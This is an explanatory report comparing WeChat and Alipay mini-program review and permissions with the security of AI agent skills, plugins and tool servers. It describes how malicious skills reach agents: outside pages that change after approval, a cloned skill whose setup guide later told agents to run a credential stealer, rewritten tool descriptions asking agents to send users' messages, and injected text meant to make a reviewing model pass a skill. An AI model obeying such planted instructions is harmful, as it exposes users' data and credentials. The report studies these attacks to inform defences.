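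The scanners' results differ partly because they look at different parts of a skill. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%. Of those it labelled suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware in a file. SkillSpector mostly reports skills whose instructions give the agent more authority than they need, which is a concern even if the author means well.

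One suspicious skill, from a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. It works as described, but it can also take commands through the messaging app Telegram, without clear limits on who may send them. This doesn't make the skill malware, but a user would want to know about it.

The comparison can't show which scanner is right, because ClawScan's verdicts are automated. ClawScan and SkillSpector both rely on language models, so they may make the same mistakes. To address this, Xiong and Zhang asked two people to judge a sample of ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The sample came from a pool of 276 skills whose scanned version they could match exactly. The best of the three scanners found 61% of the skills that the judges thought needed attention, and the worst found 22%. The pool is small and may not represent the registry. The judges flagged anything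 that deserved human review, so the percentages do not measure how well the scanners detect malware.

### What the error rates mean for a whole registry

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of malware detection. The researchers assembled 3,944 malicious skills, of which 703 came from ClawHub and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214, spread across 108 combinations of attack type, purpose and hiding place. The researchers kept a generated skill only if they observed its attack when they ran it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. For comparison, they added 4,000 benign skills from among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

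The two most important measures here are recall, the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Snyk's Agent Scan had a recall of 28.7% and a precision of 93.2%. It raised false alarms on 82 of the 4,000 benign skills (2.05%). It missed most of the malicious skills, but someone who saw only the benchmark might conclude that its alarms are nearly always right.

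Suppose a registry runs this scanner on the 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, and the 157 confirmed skills are the only malicious ones. The scanner would catch about 45 of them and also flag about 2,010 (2.05%) of the 98,223 benign skills. Only 45 of some 2,060 alarms would be correct, so precision would fall from 93.2% to 2.2%.

The scanner's recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* are the same in both cases, but the mix of skills is different. The benchmark has about one benign skill for each malicious one, while the registry has more than 600 benign skills for each malicious one. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The table applies the same calculation to five of the scanners in the benchmark.

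| Scanner | Recall | False-alarm rate | Caught, of 157 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 34 | about 100 | 26% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.05% | 45 | about 2,010 | 2.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% | 136 | about 15,200 | 0.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 146 | about 36,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 154 | about 23,000 | 0.7% |

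A larger share of the Snyk scanner's alarms would be correct if more skills were malicious. If the true number of malicious skills were ten times the 157 confirmed, the scanner's precision would rise to about 18%. If 8% of skills were malicious, the rate Koi reported for ClawHub in February, its precision would be about 55%.

Recall may also be quite different on real attacks. On the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, Snyk's scanner had a recall of 77.2%, and VirusTotal's rose from 21.6% to 87.9%. Most of these skills told the agent to install malware disguised as a prerequisite, and VirusTotal is well suited to recognising the malware. Two accounts had published 81% of them. The 157 skills in the worked example came from other registries, and a single brand impersonator made more than half of them, so these recall figures may not apply to them.

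The false-alarm rates have a similar problem, because the benign skills in the benchmark were popular and had already passed ClawHub's own screening, which includes VirusTotal. VirusTotal was therefore likely to flag few of them, and it flagged only four. In Koc and colleagues' larger collection, it flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawScan classified as clean. If those skills were in fact clean, that rate would produce about 4,300 false alarms in the worked example instead of 100. Attackers can also run a public scanner on their own skill and revise it until it passes, which no fixed benchmark measures.

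Still, a registry that reviews skills as they arrive has an easier job than one that scans its whole catalogue at once. Guo and colleagues report that major platforms were receiving more than 500 new skills a day at one point in early 2026. At that volume, a 2.05% false-alarm rate would mean about ten false alarms a day, which one person could probably check. Sentry's scanner would produce about 117, enough work for a small team. Updates to existing skills would add to both numbers. Tencent presumably pays for a much larger review operation, but WeChat earns money from its mini-programs, and a free registry may have no income to spend on reviewers.

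### What reading the code can settle

Code review works best on narrow questions. A reviewer can search a mini-program's package for `getLocation` to learn whether the program requests the user's location, unless the developer has disguised the call. The reviewer can also check the package for banned libraries and known malware. The findings hold whenever the same package runs, but they don't cover the developer's server.

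Instructions to an agent are harder for a reviewer to judge than code because their effect is less predictable, even to whoever wrote them. In Guo and colleagues' work on the benchmark, 94.5% of skills passed the sandbox test when the generator put the attack in the code. When it put the attack in the instructions, 75.8% passed, and the figure fell to 62.5% for text hidden in comments or invisible characters. The researchers counted an attack in the instructions as a pass even if the agent noticed it and refused, so the share that changed the agent's behaviour was lower.

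A reviewer must also work out what the author intended. One malicious skill in Liu and colleagues' collection told the agent to send a blind copy of certain emails to the attacker, without asking or telling the user. A company's skill for sending blind copies to its own archive could be identical except for the address, and the file wouldn't show who owned that address. The instruction not to tell the user reveals this skill as malicious, but a more careful attacker could leave it out.

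Reviewers can't avoid the problem by concentrating on scripts. Liu and colleagues found that 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in the malicious skills they studied were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable code. Some instructions in SKILL.md tell the agent to download and run a program, so the harm may still come from code, but that code isn't in the package when the reviewer reads it.

Existing defences against prompt injection do not solve this either. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) explain in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that these defences usually try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. A command in a web page, for example, is suspicious in itself. But a skill consists of commands, so a malicious command sits among dozens of legitimate ones. When Guo and colleagues tried six such defences on skills, one flagged all 4,000 benign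 skills and another flagged 3,979. The defences that flagged fewer skills missed most of the malicious ones.

### The case for model-based reviewers

A language model can compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose, which a list of forbidden words can't do. Guo and colleagues tested two scanners with and without a model. Adding the model raised Sentry's recall from 28.7% to 98.4% and Cisco's from 35.6% to 92.7%. The gain was especially large for attacks written purely as instructions, where Cisco's recall rose from 18.7% to 83.1%.

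False alarms also rose, from 548 to 937 for Sentry and from 384 to 1,465 for Cisco. Legitimate skills also install software, run commands and ask for passwords, so a model that checks for malicious intent may flag them by mistake. *SkillProbe*, which runs several model-based checks and blocks a skill if any of them flags it, rejected more than 90% of the popular ClawHub skills it examined. Popular skills may well have real weaknesses, but few registries could reject nearly all of them.

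Etteib and colleagues show that a model-based reviewer can be much more selective. In their two-stage system, a small model first processes the whole skill, and the software measures the model's attention to each passage. The idea is that an injected command must attract a model's attention to work. A larger model then reads only the highest-ranked passages and decides whether any of them is malicious. The larger model therefore reads about 2.8 times less text than it would in a full review.

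They ran the system on about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces, with a strict threshold to limit false alarms. People then reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. Another 80 were offensive tools, such as software for attacking other systems, that did not target the person installing them. More than a third of the reviewed skills were therefore malicious, compared with 2.2% in the worked example. Existing scanners had missed many of these malicious skills. Because the threshold was strict, the system probably missed others too, and nobody knows how many. It also isn't designed to find attacks in a skill's code, so a registry would need another scanner for those.

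Snyk recommends combining fixed rules with model judges. In Snyk's own test, the detectors for critical issues from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. Recall in *MalSkillBench* was far lower, at 28.7%. But the malicious skills in Snyk's test were ones its scanner had already flagged, so high recall was almost guaranteed. *MalSkillBench* also lists Snyk's scanner as purely rule-based, and may have tested a version without the model judges.

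A model that reviews skills has to read text written by attackers, which may include instructions aimed at the model. For instance, a skill could claim that a security team has already approved it. The host can limit the damage by giving the reviewing model no tools and accepting only a verdict from it, but a successful injection could still turn a fail into a pass. Fixed rules can't be manipulated by such instructions, which is a good reason to keep them for what they do well, such as recognising known malware. A registry could use a model to review the skill's instructions and reserve human reviewers for cases where the model's verdict is uncertain or the skill requires broad permissions.

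## Controlling what changes after approval

Even a perfect review covers only what exists at the time. Suppose WeChat approves the tea shop's mini-program on Monday. By Friday the shop may have written new code, or kept the same code and changed what its server sends to customers' phones, and the reviewers have seen neither change. Security engineers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem. An attacker can exploit it by submitting something harmless, waiting for approval and then changing it.

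### New versions and who delivers them

WeChat reviews each new version of a mini-program's code. According to WeChat's *Mini Program Collaboration and Release*, developers can overwrite their working versions whenever they like, but only one version can be under review at a time. Users run the online version, which stays the same until the developer releases another version that has passed review. WeChat requires the released version to match the reviewed one. Developers can release it to everyone at once, or to some users first so that a fault affects fewer people.

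The WeChat client then fetches the approved package without asking the user. It checks regularly for new versions of recently used mini-programs, and checks again whenever someone starts one that isn't already running. According to WeChat's *Weixin Mini Program Update mechanism*, a full release reaches more than 99% of users within 24 hours. If a download fails, the client opens the old copy, unless that copy is below any minimum version the developer has set.

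Delivery this fast would spread a malicious version as quickly as it spreads a repair. It is reasonably safe on WeChat because a new version must pass review before the client will fetch it.

The ban on hot updates is meant to stop developers from avoiding this review. Besides eval(), WeChat's *JavaScript support* rules out `new Function`, another way to turn text into working code. Alipay's *Mini Program Javascript Engine* lists the same restrictions and also bars timers from running text as code. WeChat's operating rules add a general ban on installing or running other executable programs. Developers can still get around these measures with a hidden interpreter.

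For mini-programs built from an uploaded package, Alipay's *Overview* requires a new version for any change to the code. Once a version has moved past its initial stage, changing the mini-program's name or logo also requires a new version.

### The list of server domains

As in the tea order, a mini-program can contact only the domains its developer has listed in advance. WeChat's *network* adds that each domain must have a filing with the Chinese authorities and a valid security certificate. Listing a parent domain doesn't cover its subdomains. A developer can't list an IP address in place of a domain name, except for devices on the user's local network. Alipay's *my.request* describes a similar list.

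If someone slipped code into the tea shop's front end to steal addresses, the client would not send them to a server that wasn't on the list. Yang and colleagues report that users can see the list on the program's "About" page.

The list itself can change, though. Many merchants have an outside firm build and run their mini-programs, and WeChat's *Configure the Mini Program server domain name* describes how such a firm's software can edit the list. WeChat allows up to 200 domains and 50 changes a month. The software interface rejects domains that lack a filing, but the instructions don't mention a new review of the mini-program. Mini-programs that use WeChat's own cloud hosting don't need to list a domain for it.

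### What the developer's server can still change

A domain list limits which servers a mini-program can contact, but not what those servers send back. Developers need to be able to change server responses without a review so that, for example, the tea shop can update a price. But the developer of the calorie counter used the same freedom to turn it into a game. WeChat's rules allow it to run security tests on a developer's server, but a test shows only how the server responded to the tester that day.

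Mini-programs can also contain ordinary web pages, which the developer can edit at any time. WeChat requires the sites to have a filing and to stay within the program's declared category, and it forbids developers from using the pages to get around its rules. WeChat can punish a developer whose edits violate these conditions, but the conditions don't prevent the edits.

Alipay's "H5+" mini-programs consist almost entirely of web pages, opened from an address that the developer supplies. The developer may need a new version to change the address, but changes to the pages themselves go live immediately, without a new version.

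In a packaged mini-program, the approved code limits what a changed server response can do. If the tea shop's server sends a sentence where the front end expects a price, the customer sees that sentence in place of the price. An agent has no such limit, so the same sentence could work as a prompt injection.

### Skills that depend on outside pages

A skill can tell an agent to open a web page and follow the directions there, and those directions can change after the skill is approved. In June 2026 AIR, the security firm that later described TrojanPony, built a skill called brand-landingpage to test this weakness. The skill contained no malicious code but pointed to an outside address that AIR controlled. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and Nvidia's, marked the skill safe. AIR then changed the content at that address, as Constantin reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every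 security scanner* (2026).

AIR distributed the skill through a popular marketplace and an Instagram advertisement. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts (The Hacker News, 2026). The payload was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

AIR sells security products, so it benefits from a large number. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed the case from the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub, and separated AIR's claims from what outsiders could verify. These records can show what the reviewers saw, but presumably only AIR has the server logs needed to count the agents that followed the link. The main lesson, which doesn't depend on that count, is that a scanner with no errors would also have passed the skill, because there was nothing malicious to find at the time of the scan.

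Someone other than a skill's author can change the outside content. Authors often put a made-up web address in an example, and somebody else can own that address. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found such domains in 349 agent skills and 359,000 files on GitHub, and that they were sending some visitors to scams. The redirects were "cloaked", meaning that other visitors saw something harmless, so a reviewer who opened the link might have noticed nothing. The scams were probably meant for people, but whoever controls such a domain could also publish instructions for agents.

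### Skills and packages that change once people trust them

An attacker can also change the skill itself. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* (August 2026) describes a campaign on skills.sh, Vercel's directory, that targeted users of the AI tool Paperclip. According to the report, the attacker copied Paperclip's public repository under a very similar name in early July. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July and were identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a step to their setup guide that told agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The skills kept their names, listings and accumulated install counts.

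The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful step was in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A person who reread SKILL.md after the change could easily have missed it.

By 2 August the family's skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total. The skills shared a repository and referred to one another, so one person could account for many installs, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected. On 11 July the directory's trending list showed 46,600 installs for six of the skills, so most of the total probably came after the change. An install led to an infection only if the agent opened the setup guide, and many agents may never have done so. Like AIR, Zenity Labs has a product to sell. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that the company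 used the findings to promote a tool that runs skills in a sandbox.

The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software. Outside researchers spotted one in less than two hours and the other within an hour. The altered skills stayed up for about three weeks, until Zenity Labs reported them. Vercel and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours. The comparison suggests that far fewer people were watching for changes to skills, though it isn't quite fair, because the PyPI packages contained malware from the start, while the skills began as clean copies.

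Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty package names that attackers seemed to be holding for later use, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. A reviewer would find nothing to object to in a package that is still empty.

Automatic updates can make such a change much faster. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension with about 2.2 million installs and a verified-publisher badge. The malicious version was available for only about 18 minutes, but GitHub's security chief named it as the source of a break-in in which attackers copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories. An agent plugin that updates itself would expose its users in the same way.

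### Tool servers that rewrite their descriptions

A tool server supplies its own function descriptions, so it can send different ones the next time the host requests them. It can do this without changing any file on the user's computer or publishing a new version in a registry.

Suppose the tea shop offers a tool server with a function that finds the nearest branch. When the user connects it, the function's description reads "Returns the three closest branches." A month later, the shop adds a line to the description telling the agent to include the user's recent messages with each request, to improve the results. The model may well do so. If the host asked for approval only at the first connection, the user has approved the original description but not the added line.

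Honest developers also rewrite descriptions, because clearer wording helps the model choose the right function. These rewrites pose a problem similar to name changes on Alipay, except that Alipay requires the developer to create a new version first.

The server can also change what the function does without changing its description. It might return the same three branches but start selling each user's location, and neither the user nor the model would see any difference.

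### What each remedy stops

The table compares the main remedies against four kinds of change.

| Remedy | Files in the package change | An outside page changes | A tool description changes | The server behaves differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinned by hash | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Publisher's signature | Stops outsiders, not the holder of the key | Misses it unless the page is signed too | Misses it unless the description is signed too | Misses it |
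| Hash of tool descriptions | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Renewed consent | Works if the host detects the change | Rarely practical | Works if the host detects the change | Misses it |
| Domain list | Misses it, but may block a download or theft | Blocks only unlisted domains | Misses it | Misses it, but limits where else the agent can send data |

Pinning means telling the host to install only one exact version. The pin should use a hash, which is a fingerprint calculated from the files, because a publisher can later attach a label such as "version 2" to different files. Someone who pinned the copied Paperclip skills on 5 July would have kept the clean setup guide, but pinning them on 12 July would have kept the malicious one, so the protection depends on checking the files before pinning them. Pinning would not have helped against AIR's skill, because the content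 behind the link changed. It also delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version and updates the pin.

A pin also works only if the host enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin and have the agent install the replacement automatically, despite the pin. AIR, which sells protection against this problem, concludes that marketplaces can't fix the flaw and that users have to update their agents. An installed skill can also tamper with other components. The Next Web reports that, without telling the user, one skill replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with a copy. To catch this, a host would have to check a skill's hash each time it loads the skill, and keep the recorded hashes where skills can't edit them.

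A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the files and that nobody has altered them since. It would stop someone who breaks into a registry and swaps a package without the publisher's key. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest. The Paperclip impostor, for example, could have signed every version. It also doesn't help if an attacker takes over the publisher's release process. Hartman reports that the group behind the Nx Console attack also planted malware in a Python package that Microsoft had officially published.

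A hash of the tool descriptions can detect the tea shop's new wording. The host records each function's name, description and inputs when the user approves the server, and compares them with what the server sends later. If anything differs, the host can disable the function until somebody has reviewed the change. The comparison is exact and takes little compute, but it flags a corrected spelling in the same way as a new instruction to send private messages. A model could sort the trivial changes from the serious ones, but it would have the same weaknesses as any model-based reviewer.

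The host has to detect a change before it can ask users to renew their consent. Renewed consent works best when the host shows exactly what changed and asks only about changes that give a component more data or power. Otherwise, a plugin like RADAAR's, which has 94 tools, could trigger a request every time its developer edits a sentence, and users would probably stop reading the requests. Renewed consent mostly fails for outside pages, because a page of live prices or news changes constantly.

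Hosts could also wait before installing an update. A one-day delay would have protected all Nx Console users from the bad version, which was available for only 18 minutes. It would not have stopped the Paperclip skills, which were malicious for three weeks. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, and it works only if someone examines the new version in the meantime. WeChat's phased release similarly reduces the number of people who receive a faulty version before the developer notices the problem.

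Domain lists are harder to transfer to agents than the other controls. A mini-program for ordering tea uses a few servers that its developer can name in advance. An agent that does research on the open web may need thousands of sites, and a list that long gives little protection. Lists also work poorly for sites where anyone can publish. The Paperclip attacker used GitHub as well as a private domain, and few coding agents can work without GitHub. AIR's skill would probably have passed a domain check too, because its author would have listed the address it depended on.

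For a skill with one narrow purpose, a list is more practical. The host could let a skill for booking meetings reach only the calendar service, so a hidden instruction to send files to a stranger would fail. The host has to enforce the list on all of the skill's network traffic, including traffic from commands the agent runs, because the model may not follow a list that is only written in SKILL.md.

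The closest equivalent to the super-apps' ban on hot updates would be a rule that a skill must contain all of its instructions. A registry would reject any skill that tells the agent to get further instructions from elsewhere. Authors would instead copy that text into the skill's folder, where it could be reviewed and pinned. The rule would have stopped AIR's test if reviewers had enforced it. But legitimate skills that link to a product's current documentation would also have to use copies, which would go out of date. A registry could allow links for reference only, but a reference page can also contain a prompt injection, so the host would still have to restrict what the agent can do after opening one.

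None of these remedies detects a server that keeps its address and description but starts handling data differently. WeChat has the same problem and can only penalise the developer once it finds out.

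## Permissions and user consent

A platform cannot see what a developer's server does with data, so it matters which data the program obtains. Super-apps control this with permissions for each mini-program. Most skills have no permissions of their own and use whatever authority the agent already has. The main check is often a prompt asking the user to approve the agent's next action.

### Two layers between a mini-program and the phone

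When an ordinary phone app wants the user's location, Android or iOS asks the user. A mini-program's request, however, reaches the operating system as a request from WeChat. If WeChat has access to the location, the operating system cannot allow it for one mini-program and refuse it for another, so WeChat needs a second layer of permission. *A Small Leak Will Sink Many Ships* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found the same two layers in all nine host apps it studied.

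WeChat groups its sensitive interfaces (the functions it offers to mini-programs) into scopes, which are named permissions for one kind of data or action. The `getLocation` call from the tea order belongs to `scope.userLocation`. According to WeChat's *To grant authorization*, the outcome of the call depends on the customer's earlier answer. If the customer hasn't answered yet, WeChat shows a prompt with the shop's stated reason. If the customer has agreed, the call goes ahead. If the customer has refused, the call fails without a new prompt, and the shop can only direct the customer to the settings page.

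Once the customer agrees, WeChat needs the location from the phone. If WeChat does not have location permission, the operating system shows a second prompt to request it. If the customer refuses, no mini-program can get the location, including the shop the customer has just approved. Most customers probably gave WeChat this permission long ago and see only the prompt about the shop.

WeChat keeps a customer's answer to a permission request until they change it in the settings or delete the mini-program. The permission covers every interface in the scope, so a shop that is allowed to read the customer's location can also receive continuous updates. WeChat has separate scopes for approximate location and background location, so a shop that needs only the customer's district can request just the approximate location.

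### Who decides about each call

Many interfaces are open to every mini-program, including some that handle personal data. For example, a mini-program can call `chooseImage` without a permission prompt because the user then has to pick the photo. Zhang and colleagues explain that host apps treat this choice as consent. `getLocation` needs a permission scope because a mini-program could otherwise use it to send the user's position without their knowledge.

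WeChat currently lists ten scopes that require the user's consent in mini-programs, including the microphone, camera, Bluetooth and step count. It no longer requires this consent for delivery addresses and invoices, probably because the user selects those on a page that WeChat provides.

The developer also needs WeChat's approval to use some interfaces, including location interfaces since 18 April 2022. WeChat's *Guidelines for Application and Use of Mini Program Geolocation Interface* require the developer to apply for each location interface and declare it when submitting the code. WeChat scans the uploaded package, and the developer can't submit it for review unless every location interface in it has been approved and declared. Under WeChat's *Request a Geographic Location Interface*, each interface is open only to certain business categories.

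WeChat refuses some applications. In July 2022 a developer applied for `getLocation` to let people check in at meetings. The developer posted the refusal on WeChat's forum under the title *我们作为第三方开发者通过 apply_privacy_interface 接口帮助客户小程序完成wx.getLocation权限申请, 一直提示审核失败*. WeChat replied that it could not find the check-in feature in the mini-program and asked for a screen recording. The developer had to show a working use for the data before any user saw a prompt.

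Other interfaces are open only to organisations. The 2023 conference version of *A Small Leak Will Sink Many Ships* reports that these make up 4.6% of all interfaces, and they usually involve data such as phone numbers. The data restricted in this way can differ between super-apps. At the time of the study, an individual developer could request a user's motion data on WeChat, while Alipay reserved it for companies.

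### Payment inside a mini-program plug-in

Payment has even stricter rules. A mini-program plug-in is a component that one developer builds for others to embed in their mini-programs. It is unrelated to the agent plugins described earlier. Suppose a courier company makes a plug-in for booking deliveries, and the tea shop embeds it. The customer believes they are dealing with the tea shop, but the payment request comes from the courier's code.

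To charge the customer, the courier has to apply for a separate payment permission, and WeChat's *Feature Page of Payment* excludes personal mini-programs even if they have that permission. When the customer taps the pay button, WeChat opens a special page that belongs to the courier's mini-program, because the plug-in can't take the payment on its own screen. This page calls a function in the courier's code, which gets a signed order from the courier's server. The customer then pays or cancels, and WeChat reports the result to the plug-in.

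WeChat's *Feature Page of Plug-Ins* describes similar pages for logging in and for choosing a delivery address. Developers cannot change how these pages look, and WeChat disables some display functions while one is open. A plug-in can therefore request a payment, but it can't disguise the page where the customer approves it. The page could still mislead the customer if its contents were wrong. For instance, the plug-in supplies the displayed amount, which has to match the order from the server.

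Alipay combines the same two checks for payments in ordinary mini-programs. According to Alipay's *Payment Capability*, the merchant needs a verified business licence, and the customer confirms the payee and the amount on a checkout page.

### Flaws in the early permission systems

Zhang and colleagues tested more than 2,580 interfaces in nine host apps, including WeChat, QQ, Alipay, Baidu and TikTok. They found at least one flaw in every host app and sorted the flaws into six kinds.

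| Kind of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Leftover files | WeChat kept a mini-program's temporary files after the user closed it, and the program could read them again later |
| Interfaces without a proper check | Alipay's city picker returned the user's coordinates if they chose the suggested city, even without location permission |
| Data shared without asking | The map service Amap, which belongs to the same group as Alipay, located Alipay users without a prompt |
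| Permissions that users could not withdraw | ByteDance's apps kept a mini-program's permissions after the user deleted it |
| Web pages that avoided the check | Web pages inside Alipay mini-programs could use the camera, photos and location after the user had refused |
| Differences between phones | iOS 14 told users when a mini-program read their clipboard, but many Android phones did not |

Most of the flaws affected people who had given a permission to the super-app but not to the mini-program. In QQ, for example, a mini-program could call one interface to centre a map on the user's position and a second to read the coordinates of the map's centre. Tencent had not put these interfaces in a scope, so QQ never asked the user for permission. WeChat's current list puts its version of the first interface under `scope.userLocation`.

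A permission prompt could also fail to protect the user's data. One version of Alipay asked whether a mini-program could read the clipboard, but the contents appeared on the page before the user answered. An earlier version had handled refusals correctly, so an update had apparently broken the check.

Zhang and colleagues reported the flaws several months before submitting the paper, and several companies had fixed theirs by the time it was submitted. Two of the flaws received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

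Host apps also had undocumented interfaces. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Uncovering and Exploiting Hidden APIs in Mobile Super Apps*, searched WeChat, its business version WeCom, Baidu, QQ and TikTok, and found such interfaces in all five. Some were for the companies' own mini-programs. For instance, WeChat let Tencent's document editor use `openUrl` to open any web address, but refused when an outside developer's mini-program tried this. But WeChat also had `private_openUrl`, which did the same thing without the check. Mini-programs could reach it by passing its name directly to the function that carries ordinary requests to the host.

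In WeChat, 39 of the unchecked interfaces used resources that Android protects with permissions. The researchers built test mini-programs that could take screenshots, read the user's phone number, search their contacts and install a harmful app. Android could not stop this if WeChat already had the permissions, because the requests appeared to come from WeChat. The researchers reported the flaws to the companies, some of which fixed them and paid rewards.

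The same team's *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2023) compared WeChat on Android, iOS and Windows. It found 17 interfaces whose permission behaviour differed across these platforms, including one that let mini-programs on Windows record from the microphone without asking. Lin later listed all 17. Eight, including `getLocation`, worked on the PC without the consent that phones required, and the other nine were not available on the PC. Tencent rated the vulnerabilities in the study as high-severity and had fixed some by publication.

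These findings show how much work the second layer requires. The host has to check every route to the data on every device, and repeat the checks whenever it adds an interface. The findings describe software from several years ago, so they don't show how many flaws remain.

### What limits a skill

An agent's host usually has no equivalent of the second layer. The operating system limits the agent as it would any other program, and the host decides which tools the model may use. But a skill runs inside the agent's existing session, with access to the same files, network and passwords as the agent. Installing a skill therefore lets its author direct the agent's existing powers, without giving the agent new ones.

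The host would also find it hard to add permissions for each skill. WeChat can identify which mini-program called `getLocation`, so its prompt can name the tea shop. An agent's model works from one combined text, so the host often can't identify which part of it led to a command. Its prompt can name the agent and the command, but may not name the skill responsible.

Users and hosts can still narrow the agent's authority. A host can withhold a tool from the model, but this achieves little if the model still has a shell, a program that runs typed commands and can use them to read files, delete them and contact websites. A sandbox is stronger because it restricts what those commands can do. For example, it might let the agent edit only one project folder and reach only two websites, whatever commands the model writes.

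Access tokens limit what the agent can do in outside services. A user who wants help with scheduling could give the agent a token that allows reading a calendar but not changing it. The calendar service enforces the limit, so it still applies if a prompt injection takes over the model. Approval prompts come last, when the agent is about to act.

The skill format's `allowed-tools` field looks like a list of permissions, but the host treats the tools an author lists there as approved in advance. In Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without asking during the turn in which the skill runs, and it can still use all the others. Unlike a WeChat scope, which lets the user decide, the field removes some of the user's decisions.

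### Excessive authority in benign skills

The October 2026 study *Beyond Maliciousness* measured how much authority skills use, separately from whether they are malicious. A language model read every file in 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub. An agent then ran nearly all of them in a sandbox, and a second model assessed the records of most runs. Each skill received one score for signs of malicious intent and another for exposure, the damage its authority could allow.

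About 70% of the skills had at least one sensitive capability. Half could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could use passwords or other credentials. Only 338 skills, or 5.4%, looked suspicious or malicious. Offensive security tools made up roughly a third of the skills with any sign of a threat.

| Verdict on intent | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
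|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 (81%) appeared benign. A perfect malware scanner would pass all of these. Many presumably need their powers, since a skill that deploys software has to run commands and use credentials. But a prompt injection or an honest mistake could do far more damage through such a skill than through one that gives writing advice.

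Combinations of powers can be more worrying than any one of them. The study found 397 skills with access to both credentials and the network, which is enough to steal a password. In 628 skills, the agent could reach private data, read untrusted content and send information out. An injection in the untrusted content could make the agent send the private data to an attacker. The researchers found that such leaks were possible in these skills but did not observe any.

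Skill authors rarely declare these powers accurately. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable metadata used the `allowed-tools` field. Of these, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something it did not need, and some did both. Only 22% were accurate. The field also cannot express access to credentials. Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions mostly found developers requesting too much, because those platforms block anything not requested. A skill's author loses little by leaving a power out. For skills, listing too much is the more dangerous mistake, because it removes prompts that the user would otherwise see.

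The study's exact figures depend on its scanner, which belongs to Metano Labs, where several authors work. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% received the same verdict. They also read 140 benign skills in full and found no missed threats, so undetected malware is unlikely to account for most of the many benign but powerful skills. The percentages may not hold for either marketplace as a whole, because the sample left out the most popular skills and unused ones, and one publisher supplied 266 of the listings.

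### Approving many actions in a row

Asking the user before each action would limit the broad authority that skills have, but super-apps don't go this far. WeChat asks once for each scope and remembers the answer, so the tea shop could show a customer at most ten prompts on one phone, and in practice would need one or two. If the customer refuses, the shop can't keep asking.

This works because each scope has fairly narrow uses. If a customer lets the tea shop use their location, the shop can misuse the location but can't read their email. But a user who tells an agent to always allow shell commands has approved nearly everything the computer can do. If the agent asks about each command instead, the user avoids such a broad grant but may have to approve dozens of commands for one task.

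*Beyond Maliciousness* cites evidence that people become used to security and permission warnings, and concludes that repeated warnings are unlikely to be enough on their own. The study didn't test how people respond to agents' prompts, so it doesn't show how quickly they stop paying attention. Still, a simple calculation shows why even a careful person might stop reading the prompts.

If a user needs 15 seconds to read a request properly and one request in 10,000 is harmful, they will spend about 42 hours reading for each harmful request that appears. If they recognise only half of the harmful requests, they will spend about 83 hours for each one they stop. In general, the reading time per harmful request stopped is *t* / (*pd*), where *t* is the time needed to read one request, *p* is the share of requests that are harmful and *d* is the chance that the user recognises a harmful one. These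 numbers are only illustrative, but *p* is likely to be small for most users. Scanners face the same difficulty when malicious skills are rare.

The user may also be unable to judge a request, which lowers *d*. A user asked to approve "Run build.sh" cannot tell from the prompt what the script does. A prompt about one action also doesn't show how that action combines with others. An agent might ask to read the user's address book to find a friend's address, and later ask to contact the tea shop's website. Both requests are reasonable, but the agent could use the second to send the whole address book to the website.

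Hosts can make approval more useful by asking less often. If the host in the example asked about only one action in 50, and these included all the harmful ones, the user would spend about 100 minutes for each harmful action they stopped, down from 83 hours. Choosing which actions to ask about is difficult because many shell commands are not as easy to recognise as needing approval as a payment or a public post.

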